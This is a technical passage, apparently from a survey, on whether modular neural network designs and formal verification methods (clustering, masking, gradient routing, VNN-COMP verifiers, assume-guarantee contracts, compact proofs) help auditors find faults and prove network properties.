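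Filan and colleagues trained small feedforward networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), then pruned 90 per cent of the weights. Some networks also had dropout, which switches off random units during training. With ten clusters, the results were:

| Training data | Dropout | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Share crossing a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 7.14 | 7.40 | 71% |
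| Digits | Yes | 6.69 | 7.42 | 67% |
| Clothing | No | 6.98 | 7.26 | 70% |
| Clothing | Yes | 6.46 | 7.34 | 65% |

Of the 40 networks behind this table, 39 were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled versions, so training creates some structure. But about two thirds of the connection weight still runs between clusters, as the last column shows, and this matters more to an auditor. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

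The n-cut also uses only the sizes of the weights, not what the network computes, so rescaling a ReLU unit can change the score while every output stays the same. Clustering units by their behaviour avoids this problem, but the clusters depend on how behaviour is measured. Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, compared methods that group units by the inputs they respond to with methods that group them by their effects on the output. Methods of the same type usually agreed, but the two types agreed little with each other. An auditor who asks for a network's modules therefore has to specify which type of grouping to use.

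### Switching clusters on and off

Training can encourage clean clusters in networks that don't form them by themselves. Filan and colleagues penalised poorly separated clusters during training. In pruned networks, this lowered the n-cut for 12 clusters from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave every unit a position in space and penalised connections by length, an idea taken from the brain, where long connections take more resources. This produced visible modules on many simple tasks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the approach to networks that learn by trial and error.

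The most thorough test of whether such modules have distinct jobs is by Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They divide the units of a layer into equal groups, in most cases four, and reward the network for

C = sum of squared weights inside groups / sum of all squared weights

In the matrix used above, C is 18/20, or 0.9. C makes the matrix look more modular than the n-cut does, because squaring the weights shrinks the contribution of the small ones that cross between groups. An ordinary network trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, had a C of only 0.6 with two groups, where chance is 0.5.

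Golechha and colleagues then switched off one group at a time to test whether it was necessary for a class of inputs, and switched off all the others to test whether it was sufficient. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But the penalty had not made the groups more specialised than those in an ordinary network trained without it, which also specialised in particular classes.

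The results were weaker in language models. With only one group switched on in a layer of a clustered GPT-2, no single group could predict the right token in 80 per cent of samples. A clustered version of Gemma, a small Google model, hardly specialised by type of chemistry question and performed worse than the ordinary version.

The clusters did have one benefit, which was smaller circuits. On CIFAR-10, circuits extracted from the ordinary network had 61 per cent more parameters on average than those from the clustered one. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connected one cluster to another, so deleting those connections can't alone explain the difference.

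The earlier *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) drew a more hopeful conclusion, but Golechha withdrew the paper in July 2025. According to the later paper, the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

### Learning which weights a job needs

Clustering starts with the structure and then looks for a function. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started with the function and searched for the weights behind it:

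1. Train a network and freeze its weights.
2. Choose one job, such as one of two sums that the network computes.
3. Give each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
4. Train these probabilities so that the remaining weights do the chosen job well, with a penalty for keeping weights.
5. Keep the weights whose probability ends above one half, and test them on the chosen job and on others.
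6. Invert the mask, so that only the weights it had removed remain, and test again.

The weights are either kept whole or removed, because scaling them could create a function the network did not have.

In one experiment, networks received four numbers and computed two sums, a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. An engineer would write one adder and use it twice, but the networks learned addition twice, in separate weights. With only the weights selected for the first sum, a network got that sum right 100 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With those weights removed and the rest kept, a feedforward network still got the second sum right 94 per cent of the time, and a recurrent one 100 per cent.

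This network has functional modules in one sense, because removing one adder does little harm to the other. But the modules correspond to separate inputs and outputs rather than to different kinds of computation. A network that had to add or multiply the same pair of inputs used many of the same weights for both operations, mainly in its first and last layers. Because the first network has duplicate adders, an auditor who corrected a fault in one would leave the other unchanged.

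Csordás and colleagues also found weights in ordinary image classifiers that were needed for only one class. Without the weights exclusive to aeroplanes, the network labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

A mask is trained, so it can mislead in the same way as the pruned circuits of weight-sparse models. The inverted mask is better evidence because it was not trained to do the second sum.

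### One module per class

In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) split already trained classifiers into one module for each class. On four sets of small images, such as handwritten digits and letters, they could reuse modules in new classifiers or replace one without retraining. The recombined classifiers were at least as accurate on test data as ordinary ones. Pan and Rajan's laboratory extended the method to convolutional networks in 2022 and recurrent ones in 2023. In its summary of the work, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), the laboratory claims that engineers can trace a faulty behaviour to a module and replace that module.

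These modules have names by construction, but tracing a fault to one of them is still hard. Suppose the runway-sign reader had a module for red signs and another for yellow ones, and the higher score decided the label. On the foggy morning, the red module gives 2.1 and the yellow module gives 2.4, so the network labels the red sign yellow. The red score may be too low, the yellow score too high, or both. Replacing either module could correct the label, so the correction alone would not show which module was at fault.

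Test accuracy is also a weak check on whether the modules preserve the original network's behaviour. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, point out that two classifiers can be equally accurate and still draw different boundaries between classes. In April 2026 they proposed a formal definition of when a network can be meaningfully decomposed. In their experiments, a decomposition passes if it meets three conditions:

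- Near the boundaries between classes, the recombined modules disagree with the original network on at most 10 per cent of inputs. "Near" means the 20 per cent of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest scores.
- For any two modules, the units they share make up at most half of the units that either one uses.
- Every module leaves out at least 30 per cent of the original units.

All three conditions are needed because 14 copies of the whole network would satisfy the first, and any small, distinct pieces would satisfy the other two, even if they were useless. Lee and colleagues froze the weights, learned a mask of units for each class and checked the results.

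| Model and task | Masking method | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, 14 text categories | Their own | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| BERT-small, 4 news topics | Their own | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| BERT-small, 14 text categories | Ordinary pruning of single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |

BERT-small is a small language transformer. Two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, failed in every configuration. Their modules agreed with the original model often enough only when they were almost identical to one another. Lee and colleagues infer that language models keep the information for each class in separate places and vision models spread it out. But one of their two language tasks also failed, so the evidence for a general difference between language and vision is weak.

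Even the one success is less modular than it looks. Each of its 14 modules keeps half the units, so together they contain seven times as many units as the original. Two halves of a network chosen at random would have an average overlap of one third, because they would typically share a quarter of the units and together cover three quarters. The largest overlap, 0.36, is barely above that. So the modules are not copies, but the overlap figure is no evidence that each one gathers units specific to its class.

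The definition also applies only to the recombined classifier. One of the 14 modules disagreed with the original network on 51 per cent of inputs near the boundary, but the other modules compensated. An auditor who studied that module to learn how the original network recognises its class could be badly misled. Lee and colleagues say that decomposition makes verification faster, but they leave testing the modules in verification to future work.

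### Modules that compete for inputs

In a mixture-of-experts network, a small part called a router sends each input to a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. The rest stay idle, so the network can have many more parameters without doing more computation per input. Developers adopted the design for efficiency, and it doesn't require an expert to have a function that a person could name.

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) compared a learned router with a method that needs none. They divided a layer of 512 units into modules, let the module with the strongest activations handle each image and set the other modules' activations to zero. One training penalty favoured a clear winner for each image, and another favoured even use of all the modules, because otherwise one module could win every time. Neither penalty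 used the images' labels.

On photographs from 100 classes, an ordinary network classified 58.8 per cent correctly and the version with four competing modules 57.8 per cent. To see whether the modules had specialised, Rossigneux and Haroun measured the mutual information between an image's class and its module, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. With four equally used modules, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39. The competing modules reached 0.65, compared with 0.04 for the equivalent blocks in an ordinary network and 0.05 for those in a network trained with the penalty of Golechha and colleagues. Some modules responded mainly to recognisable groups such as dogs or vehicles, and related classes shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

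The learned router also produced some specialisation, but at a growing cost.

| Number of modules | Accuracy, learned router | Accuracy, competition | Share of maximum information, learned router | Share of maximum information, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.6% | 57.9% | 36% | 46% |
| 8 | 55.5% | 57.8% | 38% | 43% |
| 16 | 51.0% | 56.8% | 33% | 47% |

Rossigneux and Haroun built the learned-router version themselves to compare with their own method, so other designs may do better. Their version is also a small image network in which a single module handles a whole image at that layer. The experts in a language model handle individual tokens, and knowing which tokens an expert receives may be less informative than knowing that a module receives images of dogs.

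The images a module receives also don't show what depends on it. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module it used most, removed one module at a time and recorded how many percentage points accuracy fell.

| Network | Layer | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clustering penalty | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
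| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Clustering penalty | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, the gap for competing modules was hardly larger than for arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network. The clustering penalty gave a larger gap there, though its clusters divided the classes unevenly. Competition had a clear advantage in the third layer, but the other classes still lost 9 points when a module was removed, so these modules only partly meet the definition of functional modularity. The ablations showed a less clean division than the high mutual information had suggested.

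### Confining what each part learns

With the methods so far, developers find out what job each module does only after it has taken it on, but gradient routing lets them choose the job in advance. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), the network runs as usual, but masks control which weights each training example can change. Suppose a developer wants all knowledge of virology in region B of a network and everything else in region A. When the training text is about virology, the program multiplies the slopes for the weights in A by 0 and for those in B by 1, so gradient descent changes only the weights in B. After training, the developer can delete B.

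The method depends on labels, and some virology texts will have none. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a variant called selective gradient masking, which aims to remove a model's knowledge of biology. For comparison, the researchers trained some models without the biology articles, and others without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. They found that unlabelled examples of biology knowledge mostly updated the region set aside for it. Once a region has begun to handle a subject, later examples of that subject apparently tend to strengthen that region.

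Gradient routing gives a region a known role because someone assigned it. The developer still has to check that region A did not also learn the subject assigned to region B, and deleting B also removes anything else B has learned. Like weight-sparse training, it can't help an auditor who receives a finished model.

### What modules do for an auditor

Modules should help an audit by narrowing the search for a fault. Suppose the runway-sign reader had a colour module, a lettering module and a final stage that received only a colour label and a string of letters. The investigator could look up the colour label for the foggy morning. If it was yellow, the fault arose in the colour module or before it, and if it was red, the final stage must have gone wrong.

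This reasoning requires that nothing else passes between the modules. A few stray weights might also carry the brightness of the image to the final stage, which has learned to treat dim signs as yellow. Given a dim red sign, the colour module still outputs "red", so it looks fine. The final stage also looks fine when the investigator tests it on every colour label with brightly lit signs. The fault shows up only when the extra signal indicates a dim sign, and the description of the interface omits that signal.

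An official interface can also carry information that its description leaves out. If one activation is meant to carry a sign's colour, 0.90 might mean a bright red sign and 0.95 a dim red one. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible patterns, far more than a few colours need. To test for extra information, an auditor can swap in the activation from another image with the same colour label, as in causal scrubbing. If the output changes, the interface carries more than its description allows. The modules that Béna and Goodman studied needed to exchange only one bit, but they specialised only weakly when there were dozens of connections between them.

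So far, modular training has narrowed the search modestly. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, clustered circuits were about 38 per cent smaller. Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller in weight-sparse models, though the networks and measures differ. Most modular-training experiments also divide only one or two layers, and the layers before and after them still mix everything together. If networks had clean interfaces between modules, proofs about separate modules could benefit from them more than the search would.

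After finding the right module, the auditor still has a smaller network to explain. With four equal modules, each module in Rossigneux and Haroun's second layer has 128 units with 512 incoming weights each, or 65,536 weights. Calling one of these modules "the dog module" describes the images it receives but doesn't explain how it tells breeds apart. The group of units that was necessary and sufficient for trucks might rely on the truck's shape or on the road beneath it, and switching the group on and off would give the same results either way.

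## Formal verification of whole networks and of their modules

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a network meets a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tested. If such a proof shows that the network never does anything forbidden, an auditor may not need to know how a module recognises trucks.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the problem with three ingredients: a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. The question is whether

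for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a network's output satisfies a condition Q whenever its input satisfies a condition P, or to find a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output breaks Q.

The oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and computes a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network gives the advice with the lowest score. One property requires that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". P is a range for each of the five measurements, and Q is the condition that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.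 Testers could try a million points within those ranges and still miss one that violates the property.

### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

Once we fix which ReLU units are on, the whole network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check against P and Q. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so there are up to 2^300, or about 10^90, on/off patterns to check.

No known method always avoids this explosion. Kern and Teuber note in *Modular Verification of Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-complete even for plain feedforward networks with piecewise linear units such as ReLUs. More exactly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. A computer can quickly check the right pattern of units once it is given, but finding that pattern is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether switches can be set to meet a list of conditions.

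The network of switches described earlier almost proves this, since it outputs 1 only when every condition holds. It has one loophole: a verifier considers all inputs between 0 and 1, and not just the two ends. With every switch at 0.5, the three parts of each condition add up to 1.5, so every hidden unit stays off and the network outputs 1 even if no real setting works. A second output can close the loophole by adding up

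x − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all the switches. This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The switches then have a solution exactly when some input gives a first output of 1 and a second output of 0.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built this way, with up to 100 switches. The benchmark is meant to catch bugs in verifiers by comparing their results with answers the organisers know in advance. Four tools solved all 100 cases.

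### Bounds and branches

Verifiers avoid most of the patterns by computing ranges instead. Take the XOR network, and let each input be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sum s = x1 + x2 then lies between 0 and 2, and simple interval arithmetic gives:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| h1 = ReLU(s) | 0 | 2 |
| h2 = ReLU(s − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| y = h1 − 2·h2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The output does lie between −2 and 2, but its true range is 0 to 1. The interval calculation is loose because it includes the combination h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, which cannot occur when both depend on the same s.

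Better verifiers keep track of that dependence by bounding each unit with straight lines. The first unit is always on, so h1 is simply s. The second may be on or off, but over this range it is never above s/2, and never below α·(s − 1) for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines gives

y ≥ s − 2·(s/2) = 0

y ≤ s − 2α·(s − 1)

If α is 0, the upper limit is s, which can be as high as 2. If α is 1/2, the limit is s − (s − 1) = 1, and the verifier's range is exact. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, uses gradient ascent to choose slopes such as α.

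In larger networks, even the best choice of slopes may leave the bounds too loose. The verifier then branches by picking an undecided unit and treating "off" and "on" as separate cases. In the XOR network, if h2 is off then s is at most 1 and y = s, and if h2 is on then s is at least 1 and y = 2 − s. Either way y is at most 1. If the bounds for a case are still too loose, the verifier splits it again on another unit. Twenty rounds of splitting can produce about a million cases, but good bounds usually settle many of them early. This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound.

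The proof did not use the fact that h1 adds up the inputs and h2 measures the excess over 1. The verifier would have handled any nine numbers the same way. A network can therefore pass formal verification even if nobody can say what any of its weights does.

### The state of the tools in 2026

Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP 2026. Its main track had 467 networks and 3,373 cases, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 cases (94 per cent), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108.

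The results for α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The label survives rewording | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
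| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The same | 123 | 0 | 77 |

ACAS Xu once took from seconds to days per case, and some cases never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within about two minutes each. (The 47 disproofs are useful too, since each comes with a set of measurements for which the network breaks the property.)

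The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but the winner left more than a third of their cases unsolved. Difficulty probably depends more on how many units the input set leaves undecided and how complicated the operations between them are. It also depends on how the weights implement a function. One benchmark rewrites existing networks to make the proof harder without changing any output.

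Most of the properties are local, typically covering one picture and all slight alterations of it, such as changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness scale in each pixel. Other properties require that an output rises when a certain input rises, that a prediction error stays within limits, or that a controller keeps a system safe from every starting state in a region. The shares solved don't represent results for ordinary networks, because the people who propose benchmarks often remove the easy cases. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, leaves out pictures that a basic method can already verify.

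Branching, or splitting a problem into cases, greatly increases the number of proofs a verifier can produce. SuperSimple, an entry that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never branches, produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of the gap may come from SuperSimple's weaker hardware.

None of these networks is a modern language model. The sentence classifiers come closest, but they have only 128 hidden units and take as input 30 numbers derived from another model's summary of the sentence. The proof covers only the classifier, not the model that produced the summary. The property must also hold at every point in a box around the summaries of several rewordings, and most of those points probably correspond to no sentence, so it is hard to know how many of the 662 disproofs would matter to a user.

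Verifiers also have bugs. Several tools lost points for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples, NeuralSAT for 94 of them and α,β-CROWN for one. A false claim of proof is harder to catch, since the judges penalise it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method or may be wrong, and the benchmark cannot show which, because its designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that an independent program can check, and auditors should want this too.

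### Proving two modules separately

Modules offer a way to divide the work. Suppose a network consists of module A followed by module B, and let I be a description of the signals that pass between them. The assume-guarantee rule is:

1. Prove that for every input satisfying P, the output of A satisfies I.
2. Prove that for every signal satisfying I, the output of B satisfies Q.
3. Conclude that for every input satisfying P, the output of the whole network satisfies Q.

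An assume-guarantee contract states that a module's outputs meet a guarantee whenever its inputs meet an assumption. In the rule, I is the guarantee in A's contract and the assumption in B's. Checking the modules separately is attractive because their pattern counts add instead of multiplying. If each module has 20 undecided units, the whole network has up to 2^40 patterns, or about a trillion, while the two modules have up to about two million between them.

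How much one can prove depends on I. Suppose module A takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs the pair (x, 1 − x), and module B adds the two numbers, so B's output is always 1. If an engineer describes the interface by giving a separate range for each number, the tightest correct range for both is 0 to 1, and from these ranges one can prove only that B's output lies between 0 and 2. If the engineer also states that the two numbers sum to 1, one can prove that the output is exactly 1.

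Neither module changed between the two proofs. A description can also be too strong to be true. If I said that both numbers lie between 0.4 and 0.6, step 2 would give an output range of 0.8 to 1.2, but step 1 would fail because x = 0 produces the pair (0, 1).

A verifier given the whole network would have simplified x + (1 − x) to 1 immediately. Splitting a network makes each verification problem smaller but loses any information that the interface description omits.

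### Cutting ordinary networks between layers

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automated this for networks that nobody designed as modules. Their program, CoVeNN, runs on top of an existing verifier. It cuts the network between layers, preferring places where few numbers cross the cut and pieces as large as the verifier can handle. Then it looks for an interface description that is loose enough to be true and tight enough to be useful:

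1. The verifier computes rough ranges for the signals at each cut and checks whether the last piece meets the property with those ranges.
2. If it does not, CoVeNN searches for the most extreme signals that the first piece actually produces. This gives a second set of ranges, which is usually too narrow.
3. CoVeNN proposes ranges in between, and the verifier tries to prove them.
4. If the proof fails, the verifier still reports how far it got, and CoVeNN widens the ranges to what it did prove.
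5. The next piece uses the new ranges as its assumption. The program repeats the cycle up to four times.

In an example from the paper, the rough range for one signal is −5 to 5, while the search finds only values from −2 to 2. CoVeNN proposes −3 to 3. The verifier can prove only −4 to 4, but that is tight enough to verify the second piece.

Duong and colleagues tried CoVeNN on seven networks, with 20 robustness properties for each. Four of the networks were image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers, and three were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input.

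| Method | Properties proved, of 140 |
|---|---|
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, no refinement | 45 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |
| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |
| CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | 59 |

CoVeNN proves many more properties than the two verifiers do alone, mainly because it avoids running out of memory. On their own, the verifiers exceeded the graphics card's 24 gigabytes on most of the networks. On the smallest classifier, which fits in memory, CoVeNN made no cuts and proved exactly as much as the verifier it uses. It split the deepest classifier into three pieces and proved 13 of 20 properties, while both verifiers alone proved none. Refinement helped most with the autoencoders and made no difference on two of the three classifiers that CoVeNN cut. The team did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would, so its low scores partly reflect its settings.

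These networks have at most 706,000 parameters, far fewer than VGG-16, but they strain memory because they are deep and have up to a million units, which share weights. CoVeNN also cannot find counterexamples, so it reports either a proof or "unknown". For 42 of the 140 properties, no tool in the study found an answer.

### What designed modules could add

CoVeNN cuts a network wherever it is convenient, so its pieces are not modules in the sense of parts with distinct jobs. It describes each interface with one range per signal, and the signals have no stated meaning. Separate ranges cannot record that two signals sum to 1. If CoVeNN had to cut between modules A and B above, it could not prove a range narrower than 0 to 2, however much it refined the interface description.

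An engineer who designs the modules can choose the interface. It could be narrow, with one signal where an ordinary layer has thousands, so that a contract has less to describe and loses less information. The signals could also have meanings that suggest the right contract. If two signals are the probabilities of "red" and "not red", an obvious contract is that they sum to 1.

Contracts would also expose the stray connections that make modular networks misleading. In the runway-sign reader imagined earlier, a few weights carried a picture's brightness to the final stage, which was supposed to receive only a colour and some letters. To prove anything about the final stage, the verifier must account for every signal that enters it. Either it would find the brightness values that lead to the wrong label, or the engineer would have to mention brightness in the contract. If the colour module later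 needed retraining, the engineer would only have to prove that the new version meets the old contract, not prove the rest again.

These advantages are plausible but mostly untested. CoVeNN's experiments don't compare designed modules with arbitrary cuts. Even with a good interface, the hardest part of verification remains. The final stage of the sign reader would be easy to verify because its inputs are only a handful of colours and letters, but verifying the colour module would still require proving that it outputs "red" for every possible picture of a red sign.

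### A car that changes controllers

Engineers have had more success verifying modules that take turns than modules inside one network. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, proved that a simulated racing car can drive any track made from five kinds of segment without hitting a wall. The segments are a straight and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. The car navigates with a laser scanner that measures the distance to the walls.

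They trained one small network for each angle of turn, reused the 90-degree one on straights, and mirrored both for left turns. Another network, the mode predictor, looks at the laser scan and decides which controller should drive. The proof has two parts:

- If the car enters a segment anywhere in a stated entry region, it reaches the exit region without a crash.
- The exit region of every segment leads into the entry region of every other.

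Together these cover tracks of any length and order. Straights can be arbitrarily long, so they need a separate argument showing that the car keeps returning to a small set of positions and headings as it moves forward.

The interface here is the car's position, heading and speed. These quantities are familiar and an engineer can measure them from outside the network, so the contract is easy to write, unlike one for the signals between two layers. The proof can also hold when a module makes some mistakes. The mode predictor sometimes mistakes a sharp turn for a straight when the corner is too far away to see, and the proof allows for this by covering the controllers and the predictor together.

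The program that searched for suitable entry regions found a tiny one, 8 centimetres wide, with a speed of exactly 2.4 metres per second and a heading within about a quarter of a degree. The proof used slightly larger regions, and the team divided the one for each turn into 1,000 pieces. Each piece took between 6 and 12 hours on average, so the four turns needed about 36,500 hours of computation in total. Only about 5 per cent of that time went on the neural networks, and the rest went on the car's motion and on working out which wall each laser ray would hit.

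Modularity helped with training as well. The team also trained single networks of several sizes to drive a whole track, and none completed a lap. A larger single network or a different reward might have worked.

### Whether understanding shortens a proof

An explanation of a network can be useful to an auditor even if verifiers can do without one. For example, it can shorten a proof about the network's accuracy over all inputs, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

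"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Ordinary interpretability methods showed that the attention on a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by 1, and that the model copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The paper turns this explanation into 102 proof strategies, which differ in how much of it they use.

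| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division into attention, copying and a direct path | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the leftovers | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points of accuracy. It can be this short because, if order doesn't matter and the largest number dominates, checking a few worst-case combinations covers all the others. The next step shortens the proof much less and loses far more accuracy.

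The loss comes from the parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. These parts introduce small errors that mostly cancel in practice, but the proof must add them all up unless someone can prove that they cancel. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

A second obstacle was that people had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to derive one from a crosscoder, a trained tool that describes a model's activations at many layers with a single set of features. The proof limits the error at each layer by

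error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.1, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and about 102 after ten. For a small model that writes children's stories, the resulting limit for the whole model was too loose to prove anything, though within a single MLP layer it was informative.

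Part of the error arises because several features act on the same unit at once, so the researchers penalised this overlap when training the crosscoder. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63 per cent of the performance that all the features recover, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. This should make proofs tighter, but the penalty changes only the crosscoder's description of the model, not the model itself.

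α,β-CROWN can verify VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, but each proof covers only one picture and its near neighbours. Gross and colleagues' proofs cover every input their toy transformer can receive, so they take more ingenuity even though the model is far smaller. Auditors usually care more about proofs that cover every input, but brute force becomes impractical sooner for these as models grow.

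*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can also be used to grade explanations. A better explanation should yield a tighter bound, a shorter proof or both, whether or not it sounds convincing. This test is stricter than an ordinary ablation test, which doesn't look for the worst possible replacement.

Verification can also help interpretability directly. Researchers usually observe a mechanism on one input at a time. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compute bounds on a transformer's attention for all inputs within a small distance of a given one, which lets them certify, for example, that the same tokens receive the most attention throughout. Such a certificate establishes that the observation is not limited to a single input, but it does not explain what the attention is for.

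### Properties nobody can write down

A verifier needs P and Q in mathematical form. For ACAS Xu, engineers could write "directly ahead and approaching" as ranges of angle and speed. For the camera that reads runway signs, P would have to be "all pictures of a red sign in fog", and no formula defines that set of pixel values.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual substitute. Engineers draw a small region around each picture they have and require that the label stay the same within it. A proof that the network meets this requirement rules out certain unusual errors near known pictures. A picture of a foggy morning unlike any in the collection falls outside every region, so the proof doesn't cover it.

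Another approach is to put a second network in front of the first. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a controller uses camera pictures to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. A generator network produces these pictures from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. P is then a range for each of the four numbers. α,β-CROWN and eight other tools proved or disproved the property in all 60 cases. The guarantee covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that real pictures resemble them.

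### Real numbers and computer numbers

Many verification algorithms analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the computer running it rounds after every step. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A property such as "this output never exceeds 0.6" can therefore hold or fail depending on the order of addition, which varies across chips and software.

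The VNN-COMP organisers had to change their rules because of this. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample counts against a rival's proof only if it satisfies the conditions exactly when the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. A counterexample that misses an output condition by no more than 0.0001 still earns the tool its points. Ladner and colleagues admit that this is a compromise, since the reference software rounds too. Some verifiers account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, computes bounds that allow for it when run on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

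There is a similar gap between the files that store a network. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers examine a copy in a standard exchange format, whose documentation defines some operations only loosely. An aircraft would run another version, converted for its own computer. A proof about one version applies to the others only if someone shows that any differences in their behavior are too small to make the proven property false.

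The timing of a computer can matter to a proof as much as its rounding. Ivanov and colleagues first assumed that the car could change controllers at the exact moment it entered a new segment, and 20 pieces per turn were enough for the proof. A real controller acts only at intervals, such as every tenth of a second, in which the car travels about 25 centimetres. Allowing for these intervals raised the number of pieces per turn to 1,000.

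### Contracts around models too large to verify

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want engineers to limit the role of a large general-purpose model, because they believe nobody will prove such a model correct. In a self-driving car, the model would only turn camera images into an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, and conventional software would plan from that list.

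The model would come with a contract that states assumptions and guarantees. The assumptions might cover lighting, sensor quality and available time, and the guarantees might cover the size of the model's errors and how it expresses uncertainty. If an assumption fails, the model should output "unknown" instead of a guess. A monitor would check for violations and, if it detected one, switch to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

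The paper is a research agenda, and it states that writing a contract down does not guarantee anything. Existing methods can prove that the conventional parts meet their contracts. The evidence that the model meets its contract would often be statistical, so the conclusion about the whole car would be statistical too. The step from picture to list is the weakest, because a list can have the right format and still leave out a pedestrian.

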